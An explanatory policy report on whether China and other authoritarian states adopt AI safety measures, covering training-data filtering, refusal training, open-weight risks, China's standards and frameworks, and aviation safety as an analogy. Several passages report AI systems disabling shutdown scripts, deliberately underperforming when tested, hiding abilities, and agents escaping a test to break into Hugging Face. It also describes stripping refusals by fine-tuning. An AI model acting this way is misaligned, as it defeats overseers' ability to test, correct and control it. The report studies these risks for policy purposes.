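# Will authoritarian states adopt AI safety measures, and what does that do to the race for advanced AI?

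## What does it mean for a state to adopt AI safety measures?

AI safety measures are the steps developers take to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because a person misuses it or because the system does something nobody asked it to do. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without help. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Developers in the United States and China are racing to go beyond these and build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work. Many writers call such systems AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence.

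A government can require safety measures, recommend them, ignore them, or require them of everyone except its army and police. An authoritarian government's choice affects other countries, because software spreads across borders and because rival developers watch each other when deciding how careful to be.

### What the measures are

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, sorts technical measures by whether they apply during training, when a company puts the model into a product, or after people have begun to use it. For states, it is more useful to sort measures by who can remove them. A built-in safeguard is part of the model and goes wherever the model goes. A service safeguard runs around the model on the operator's own computers. Testing and decisions about access determine who gets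 the model.

Suppose someone who has studied biology for a couple of years wants a model's help making a virus spread more easily. The developer's earliest defence is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compiled a list of key terms from documents on risky biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8% of the main training text. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to recheck the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored those it classed as harmless.

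The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models did as well as before on unrelated subjects, and they resisted relearning even when the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. But a model can still use the relevant papers if someone pastes them into the conversation. The researchers also measured knowledge with exam questions on related but harmless biology, which does not directly measure whether anyone could make a weapon.

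Refusal training comes later and leaves the knowledge in the model. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. If people rate refusals to improve viruses highly, the model learns to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, writing their own attacks and training the model to resist them. This helps, but not enough to rely on alone. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who craft inputs to get around a model's safeguards still succeed about half the time if they have ten tries.

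A model might also mislead the people who run it. Developers train against this by rewarding truthful answers, including answers about what the model can do. In the virus example, the danger is that a model hides its abilities in a safety test and so passes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists keeping a model's written-out reasoning honest and legible, so that people can monitor it, as a research priority, which suggests that this kind of training is still unfinished.

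If the person uses the developer's website, service safeguards also apply. One filter can check the question before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before the person sees it. Staff who monitor the service can notice and ban an account that keeps asking about the same subject.

Before any of this, the developer has to decide whether to release the model and to whom. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues recount. Under staged access, a few vetted users get a model first, which for the virus would mean established laboratories and not the person in the example. The recent cases mostly concern hacking. Google gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cybersecurity experts first, then to trusted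 partners and then to paying subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time for assessments of what the model could do.

### Open and closed models

Much of this changes if the person can download the model. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a service. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. People often call such models open-source, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, objects that open-source software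 has to meet ten criteria and that the licences of some open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, do not meet them. Developers may also keep the training data and code private.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the filters on a company's website do not necessarily accompany a copy of the model that runs somewhere else. Safeguards built into the model do go with its weights, but the new owner can try to remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The technique used to teach a model to draft contracts can also teach it to stop refusing requests. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a family of methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data held up far better in the experiment by O'Brien and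 colleagues, presumably because the model had little dangerous knowledge to recover.

Distillation lets a developer copy another model's abilities without its weights, by training a new model on the other model's answers. This works on closed models too, because their answers are for sale. The new model picks up any caution reflected in those answers but not the filters around the original model, so its developer has to decide whether to add filters and other safety measures.

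DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, adopted a policy in December 2026 for releasing model weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will test models meant for download with the service safeguards switched off. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, loss of control), DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it can document a margin of safety that the company itself judges sufficient.

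### Three purposes under one word

So far "safety" has meant preventing misuse, which is harm that people do with an AI system through attacks, weapons or crime. Safety measures can also aim to prevent loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A government may also want content control, which makes a model avoid speech that the government forbids, including political speech.

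American developers tend to write about the first two. The risk framework of xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, has two major categories, malicious use and loss of control. In China, all three appear together. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. They found the familiar concern with "information content risks" alongside discussions of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and of keeping humans in charge, with circuit breakers for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, however, and they write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulations.

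Language makes it harder to tell the purposes apart. Mandarin generally uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), and only context shows which is meant. In official usage, the word also has a political meaning. According to Decoding China's *Security*, the main goal of what the state calls comprehensive national security is to protect the Communist Party's hold on power.

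Two cases in Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) show how much the meaning of *anquan* (safety/security) can vary. China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content. In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. This call came after food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, while the document addressed AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not say which ones.

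China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A draft Chinese standard on generative AI services gives that argument some support. According to the translators' note in CSET's English version, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the draft mainly targets content the party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying and defamation as well as criticism of the party's monopoly on power. Still, a state that censors may also be afraid of engineered viruses, and its censorship is not evidence against that.

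Developers can use the same techniques for AI safety and for political censorship. They can filter training data to remove a recipe for a nerve agent or the history of a massacre, and they can train a model to refuse questions about either. Developers in a country with strict content control therefore know how to build safeguards, but they may not have built safeguards against misuse and loss of control. A model that never discusses forbidden political subjects may still explain how to break into a power station.

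### Four tests of adoption

A state can "adopt" a safeguard in several senses, and arguments about China are often confused because one side means a regulation and the other means how the models behave. Four tests distinguish these senses.

1. Rule: a law, standard or order calls for the safeguard.
2. Practice: developers put it in.
3. Performance: it works when somebody tests it.
4. Own use: the state keeps it in the systems that its own army, police and agencies run.

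Safeguards against hacking are one kind of AI safety measure. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft rule that would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A month later, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released models with weaker offensive abilities. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) points out that the draft was only a proposal, so the developers had acted before there was a rule to follow.

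It is less clear how well the safeguards work. A US–UK government analysis that Webster cites found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and new tests are needed to know whether its successor does better. Even if the draft became law, it would barely change how the state itself uses AI, because an export ban lets the state keep at home what it forbids companies to send abroad. An analyst whom Ding and Anderson quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

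A state can also adopt a rule without it being clear that developers follow it. China's generative AI standard is now final, but CSET writes in a note to that version that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers. It is also hard for outsiders to see what developers do in practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Some of the other models may have been tested without the results being published.

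Democracies can fail any of these tests as well, so a comparison has to put the same questions to both.

### Which states, and what the worry is

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers the voters cannot remove in a free election and whose courts, press and parliament cannot stop them. This is a matter of degree, and some countries fall in between, but China is clearly authoritarian because one party holds power and allows no rival.

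China is the most important authoritarian state for this question because it builds frontier AI. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the United States and China as the two major driving forces of frontier AI, and the usual estimate puts the best Chinese models some months behind the American ones. Other authoritarian states build some models too. For example, CSET lists a developer in the United Arab Emirates among the makers of capable open models. But most of these states mainly have to decide how to use models made by others. A government that buys access to a closed service is subject to the operator's filters and can lose its account. If it instead downloads an open-weight model, it can run the model without filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, without outsiders necessarily finding out.

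A developer that keeps safeguards gives up time, money or capability to do so, and a rival that skips them may get to advanced AI first. OpenAI, for instance, scrapped an update of its Astra model in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and released a replacement nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pass them. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and complains that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

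The worry rests on two assumptions, that safeguards hold a developer back enough to decide a race and that the rival does without them. People who accept both have proposed two political remedies. One is for democracies to reach advanced AI first and keep their lead, so that the leading states answer to voters and have room for some caution. The other is open-source development, in practice mostly the release of open weights, so that many people can inspect the technology and no single government or company controls it. It is difficult to pursue both fully, because rivals can also download open weights.

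## Does an authoritarian government have reasons to want safe AI?

An authoritarian government has good reasons to want AI that it can control, and weaker reasons to want AI that is safe for everyone else. It also has reasons to hurry and to keep quiet when something goes wrong. AI has produced few large accidents, so much of the evidence about which of these motives such governments act on comes from nuclear reactors, epidemics and airlines.

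### Fear of losing control, fear of losing the race

A ruling party tends to fear any power it does not control. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how the Chinese Communist Party let personal freedoms grow along with the private economy but kept strict controls on the media and academia, and never allowed independent organising. A party that cannot tolerate an independent trade union would probably also worry about AI that acts independently.

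Chinese officials have stated this fear explicitly. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a 2024 safety framework drafted under China's internet regulator could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The drafters added in the 2025 version, the non-binding framework that Sheehan and Singer examined, that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert writing on the regulator's website called this a danger to human survival.

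Fear of uncontrolled AI leads a government to restrain its own developers only if it thinks they are the likely source of the danger. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters. A government that sees the threat as foreign will want better defences and perhaps stronger models of its own, but it has no obvious reason to slow its own developers.

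A disaster would also threaten the party's legitimacy. Because voters never chose it, the party has to justify its rule by keeping order and raising living standards, and a blackout or an epidemic caused by a Chinese model would damage both claims. But fear of blame gives officials a reason to conceal accidents as well as to prevent them. Concealment takes less work in advance, and it is tempting when officials think they won't be caught.

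Local officials have little to gain from slowing AI development. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society's China centre reports learning at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and taxes, innovation and social stability. Suppose a city's best AI company wants to release a model before it has finished testing. An official who delays the release will certainly give up some jobs, tax revenue and innovation. In return, the official protects stability against an accident that probably would not have happened, or would have happened somewhere else.

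A government that fears falling behind may also take more risks with AI. In the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that a challenger in a great-power contest usually accepts more risk than the country in front. They point to China's goal of becoming the world's premier AI innovation centre by 2030.

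Chinese leaders probably do not see the race this way now. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, thinks that by emphasizing the wide spread of AI, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months decides everything. Graylin found that Chinese labs treat AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it as a system "smart enough to do human work". If this is right, the pressure to skip safety work to gain a few months is weaker than Drexel and Kelley suppose. However, some of Graylin's contacts said that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They were also asking for American chips, so they had a motive to say this, but the claim is plausible because testing uses computing power that a lab could use for training.

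### What the ruler and the public each want

Rulers and citizens both want to prevent an AI system from escaping its operators' control, or an attack from shutting down the electricity grid. A dictator needs electricity too, and an AI system that no one controls is also a danger to him. Even here their interests don't fully overlap, because the state may want attack tools for itself.

An authoritarian government and the people it rules have different interests when AI is used for surveillance and repression. Drexel and Kelley say the Chinese government's use of AI against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, is already a catastrophe. It did not require any AI system to malfunction. A system that identifies members of a minority accurately, keeps its data secure and never acts without orders would be safe by the ruler's standards but more dangerous to its victims than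 a faulty one.

A ruler who wants obedience has reason to adopt some AI safety measures but not others. Every ruler depends on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that obeyed only the leader would remove this check. Research on preventing loss of control would help to build such systems, while training models to refuse some orders would get in the way. A ruler could sincerely fund research into controlling AI and still order the police to use models with the refusals removed. Such a state would fail only the own-use test of adoption.

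A leader whose officials hide bad news has a selfish reason to want a model that reports it. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous. Content control could make this worse, because a developer who trains a model to avoid politically awkward facts cannot be sure that it will report them to the leader unprompted.

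### The accident argument

Drexel and Kelley claim that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They begin with Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a flawed reactor design and operator errors led to an explosion in 1986. The explosion released 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb, and the authorities' bungled response made the disaster worse. Their argument about China covers both how accidents start and how they grow.

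Drexel and Kelley argue that censorship leads to accidents by producing "disaster amnesia". In the United States, news of a derailment or a poisoning creates pressure for new rules. In China, the state limits such news, so the public cannot demand change and companies face few consequences for carelessness. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley connect this to a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But they also note that China grew rich while its technology advanced quickly, which could explain the optimism even without censorship.

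Accidents grow because officials hide them from their superiors. In the 1990s at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the early reports, and many of them were promoted even after the suppression became known. The government covered up the 2002 outbreak of SARS, a lethal respiratory disease, for about four months; the virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The government then spent $850 million on a public health system meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet seven million people left Wuhan between the first recorded case of COVID-19 in December 2019 and 20 January 2020, when the government acknowledged that people could infect each other.

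The COVID case is the most troubling of these for AI because local officials had their own reasons to wait, even though the leadership knew about the problem, had paid to fix it and had good reason to want early warning. A lab that notices one of its models copying itself to an outside server would face a similar choice about whom to tell and when.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often accidents happen. Drexel and Kelley picked disasters, so their list cannot show how often authoritarian states run dangerous technology without one. Democracies have had disasters too. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences that people who expect the worst AI accident to happen in China have in mind both Chernobyl and Bhopal, the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in India, which was a democracy at the time.

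Events since 2023 have not clearly supported the claim either. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Drexel and Kelley did concede that the United States runs a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in new capabilities. The intrusion is publicly known because Hugging Face disclosed it. A similar accident inside a Chinese developer's own network might never become public, so known incidents are not enough to determine which country is more dangerous.

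### How China made flying safe

Civil aviation is the best counterexample. In the second half of 1992, five crashes in China killed 310 people, slightly more than a fifth of the world's deaths in civilian air crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993). Incidents that threatened the safety of Chinese passenger flights rose from 17 in the 1980s to 31 in the 1990s, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures cited in *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* (2022). However, China also had many more flights by then.

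By 2007 Chinese airlines had lower fatal-accident rates than American or European ones, as Pasztor (2007) reported in the Wall Street Journal, even though the country's air traffic was growing at twice the world average. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009) credits the regulator for this record. In 2021, counting only planes heavier than 5.7 tonnes, China had no accidents, compared with 0.57 per million departures worldwide and 0.69 among American aircraft.

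From 2008 to 2021, the accident rate for large commercial aircraft in China was far below the global rate. One year without an accident would prove little, but this period is long enough to rule out luck as the main explanation. Caixin's *Grim End to China's 12-Year Airline Safety Streak* (2022) reports that China's first deadly airline crash in 12 years came in March 2022, when a China Eastern flight with 132 people aboard plunged into a hillside.

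Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul* explains how China made flying safer. From the mid-1990s, Boeing, Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration trained Chinese pilots and controllers and helped rewrite the rules, but crash rates stayed high. They fell after 2002, when the leadership put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the aviation regulator. Yang could shut down airlines that broke the rules and fire regulators who failed to enforce them. He stood to lose his own post if safety did not improve, and the 2008 Beijing Olympics gave him a deadline. He let foreign investigators visit crash sites and allowed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to audit Chinese carriers and publish the results.

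American rules protect pilots and technicians who report mistakes. In China, people feared that they would be punished for reporting. Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences that his early interviews suggest the Chinese regulator responded by punishing people more for failing to report. Both countries ended up with rigorous reporting. Ding's finding was preliminary, but it is a problem for the argument that safety requires a free press.

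### Why airlines improved and epidemic warnings did not

Authoritarian rule alone cannot explain the difference between the airlines and the disease-warning system, because the same government ran both. Part of the explanation is that an airline's failures are harder to hide. When an airliner crashes, relatives, insurers and the manufacturer all know within hours. Early in an epidemic, the evidence may be only a few unusual cases, which a local official can still hope won't spread.

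Outsiders could also put pressure on Chinese airlines. The FAA could bar them from American airports, and Chinese officials knew it. Passengers who are afraid of one airline may avoid others too, so the whole industry had an interest in improving its weakest members. Jeffrey Ding found that international industry associations in aviation and nuclear power do much of this work in private, where companies will share data they would be embarrassed to make public. No comparable outsider could check on a hospital in Wuhan in December 2019.

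Like China's state-run airlines, its military has had fatal crashes, but few details of the military crashes are available, according to ABC News' *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines*. The military's safety may have improved as much as the airlines' did, but outsiders can't tell.

Graylin reports that Chinese AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so foreign customers could insist on independent audits, much as the FAA insisted on aviation standards. In most other ways, AI looks less promising than aviation did. American officials and manufacturers wanted Chinese aviation to be safe and to keep growing, whereas Washington now restricts the chips that Chinese AI developers need. Yang could copy a rule book that already worked, but AI doesn't have one yet. An AI failure may also go unnoticed for a long time, especially if it happens inside a lab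 or the model is good at concealing it.

Jeffrey Ding adds that people have no concrete picture of an AI accident to prepare for, and that new safety regimes have usually followed a severe loss of life. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for instance, formed after Chernobyl. This pattern is worrying for AI because its first large accident might be impossible to contain.

### Companies that depend on the state

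A government that wants safeguards still has to get companies to build them, and China's government has unusual leverage over its companies. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that Chinese AI companies anticipate what the state wants because they depend on it for permission, money and computing power. They cannot legally offer a generative AI service to the public without registering it, and 748 services had been registered by the end of 2025. Local governments also subsidise their computing. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, for example, repays 40% of the cost if a company uses Chinese chips and 30% if it does not. Once engineers have built their software around the subsidised chips, switching to others is expensive.

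Leaving China may not free a company from the government's control either. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, took American investment and built its product on American models. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 a Chinese review body ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal, and the authorities barred the company's co-founders from leaving China.

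Sun wrote about why companies chase capability, but the same mechanism should work for whatever the state rewards. If Beijing tied its computing subsidies to tests for dangerous behaviour, developers would probably start testing. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot seem to have anticipated the state's wishes in this way when they weakened their models' hacking abilities while an export ban was still a draft. The mechanism also means that companies will do little about risks the state does not mention. Graylin's contacts at the frontier labs generally treated safety as compliance and already found the rules burdensome.

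The theory fits the best developers less well than the average one. Graylin and colleagues report that training frontier models in China still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which labs access through partners abroad, and that companies planning to expand overseas often resist state shareholders. Sun argues that American export controls push companies back towards the state by making foreign chips scarce, but concedes that the controls stop having this effect if Chinese chips are too weak to train competitive models. For now the strongest labs can get chips and money from sources other than the state, though after Manus they have little reason to think this puts them beyond its control.

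### Xi's speech and the dispute over sincerity

Xi Jinping made four recommendations in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The first concerned openness and economic development, and the second concerned risk. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", and later for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with American export controls in mind. He said China's own AI should advance "with both speed and stability", but did not say which a developer should put first when it cannot have both.

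Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She thought his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. But in Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found it unclear whether China's leaders share the worry of safety researchers abroad that a system may pursue aims its makers never intended.

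According to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. Lu said the shift came as the models neared the frontier because China now needs to show foreign governments and customers that it takes their fears seriously. Lu would not say whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Whatever the motive, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers can publish.

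This argument began before the speech. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, made the favourable case that the government and researchers knew the risks and were working on them, more than outsiders appreciated. Later that year, Sheehan agreed that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but found it still linked to geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology.

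People disagree about how seriously China takes AI safety, and its safety association gives evidence for both sides. The association is a network of research institutes that began work in February 2025. Its leaders include a former vice minister of foreign affairs, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a senior adviser to the cabinet. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that the association was mainly a way of talking to foreigners, with no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

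A year later, Paul Triolo and Graylin came back from the same conference with rather different impressions. Triolo, who also writes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and described a maturing network of institutes that can test advanced models. One leading safety researcher joked to him that the remarks "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from the labs' priorities. These accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was describing the companies and officials who would have to act. Xi and the institutes seem to have become concerned before those companies and officials did.

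Sincerity may also matter less than this debate assumes. Chinese officials had selfish reasons to fix the airlines, including the Olympics and access to American airports, but those motives didn't make passengers any less safe. It mattered more that somebody had the power to ground a plane. The closest candidate for that role in AI is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both builds and tests frontier models. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand to see another company's model before release, or that a bad test result would automatically affect whether regulators approve the model.

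## What do China's rules require of AI developers?

Chinese regulators can already keep AI services off the market if they generate text, images, audio or video for the public. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, finished its rules for such services. They released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to The Standard. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so the government let Chinese companies lose time in a new market because it first wanted a safeguard, mainly control over political content.

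### A chatbot on its way to the public

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a safety assessment and a filing with the CAC for any service offered to people in China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot plainly could. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the numbers these services have to meet. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

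An appendix to the standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

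The company starts with its training data. Before it collects text from a website, it has to check a random sample and exclude the whole site if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. It has to check again after collecting the text. It can use foreign data if it combines them "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard sets no ratio. It then has to filter all the remaining data. To verify the filtering, assessors read at least 4,000 items by hand and run software over at least 10% of the data. At least 96% of the items read by hand and 98% of those checked by software must be clean.

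Once the company has trained the model, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines the model's answers as its direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass this part of the assessment by adding a good filter to a model that lacks built-in safeguards.

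A separate test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The questions a model should answer have to include some about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse all political questions. The model has to answer them acceptably, which takes more work than blocking a list of banned words and gives the state more influence over what people read.

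The CAC can use the standard when it handles filings. The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, so in principle a company could ignore it. But the company would presumably have to convince the regulator in some other way, and following the standard is easier.

Once the service launches, the company must screen what users type, suspend those who keep entering forbidden material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must also label generated images and videos. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated content to have a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. The company must assess the model again after an important update.

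### What the tests leave out

The 31 risks do not include knowledge of weapons, help with hacking or loss of control. A regulator could interpret some categories, such as "endangering national security" or "promotion of terrorism", broadly enough to cover a recipe for a nerve agent. But a company could also pass the assessment without anyone asking its chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus.

Adding weapons to the list would not be enough, because the test measures an average. Suppose regulators made weapons knowledge the 32nd type and required 20 questions about it, the minimum for most types outside politics and discrimination. A model could give a dangerous answer to all 20 and still reach 90%, as long as it did well on everything else. Averaging makes much less sense for weapons knowledge, where a single answer could help someone start an epidemic, than for ordinary offensive content,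 where each bad answer does limited harm.

Still, Chinese companies already have the filtering and refusal training that protection against misuse would need. The standard also requires them to check regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and to monitor user input for attacks. Suspending accounts would work against would-be hackers as well as dissidents. Fewer of these measures would help against loss of control. The standard requires emergency measures, but its main tests are questions and answers, which reveal little about what a model does when it has tools and several hours to work.

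TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the standard builds on, also called for a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model. This counts as a safety measure in the broad sense of the Chinese term *anquan* and could help prevent sabotage, but it would not make a model less likely to help with an attack.

Like the 2023 rules, the standard covers only services offered to the public. It does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, an unreleased research model, or a system that the army runs for itself, however dangerous it is. This leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, and a Chinese developer running the same test would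 not yet have had a public service to file with regulators.

Models that run on a phone or another device fall under the standard if they are part of a public service. The provider must put a security module on the device, with a log of safety events and a keyword library that updates whenever the device goes online. The module is meant to keep the service's safeguards in place when the model runs on a user's device. It works only while the user keeps the provider's software, and someone who downloads open weights and runs them privately never has to install it.

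### Three frameworks in three years

Chinese experts on AI standards list many more dangers than the binding rules cover. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published three non-binding AI Safety Governance Frameworks under the CAC's guidance, one each September since 2024.

The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. It covered the risks that AI could compete with humans for control and could help people without expertise build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the first version as closer to a declaration of goals and principles than to a set of instructions.

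Version 2.0 was more specific about weapons. Sheehan and Singer think it may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with military uses. The drafters feared that extremists could get such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. They proposed keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. This would help, but not against retrieval, as the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed.

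It was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. The drafters worried that a flaw in one open model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". They proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Their criticism seems fair, since assessing a flaw doesn't stop a criminal who already has the weights.

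The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 makes preventing loss of control a governance principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported.

Other official documents were more restrained. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a government white paper on arms control mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways AI could help with weapons or hacking. The same newsletter covers a study in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

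TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. It also cites a case in which models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds very much like the Hugging Face intrusion. The framework adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether it develops faster than they can foresee or control.

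They criticize both open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. Outsiders have difficulty auditing a closed model's safeguards, and users cannot adjust them. This describes the trade-off fairly, and more directly than 2.0 did, though it also suits a country whose companies mostly publish their models' weights.

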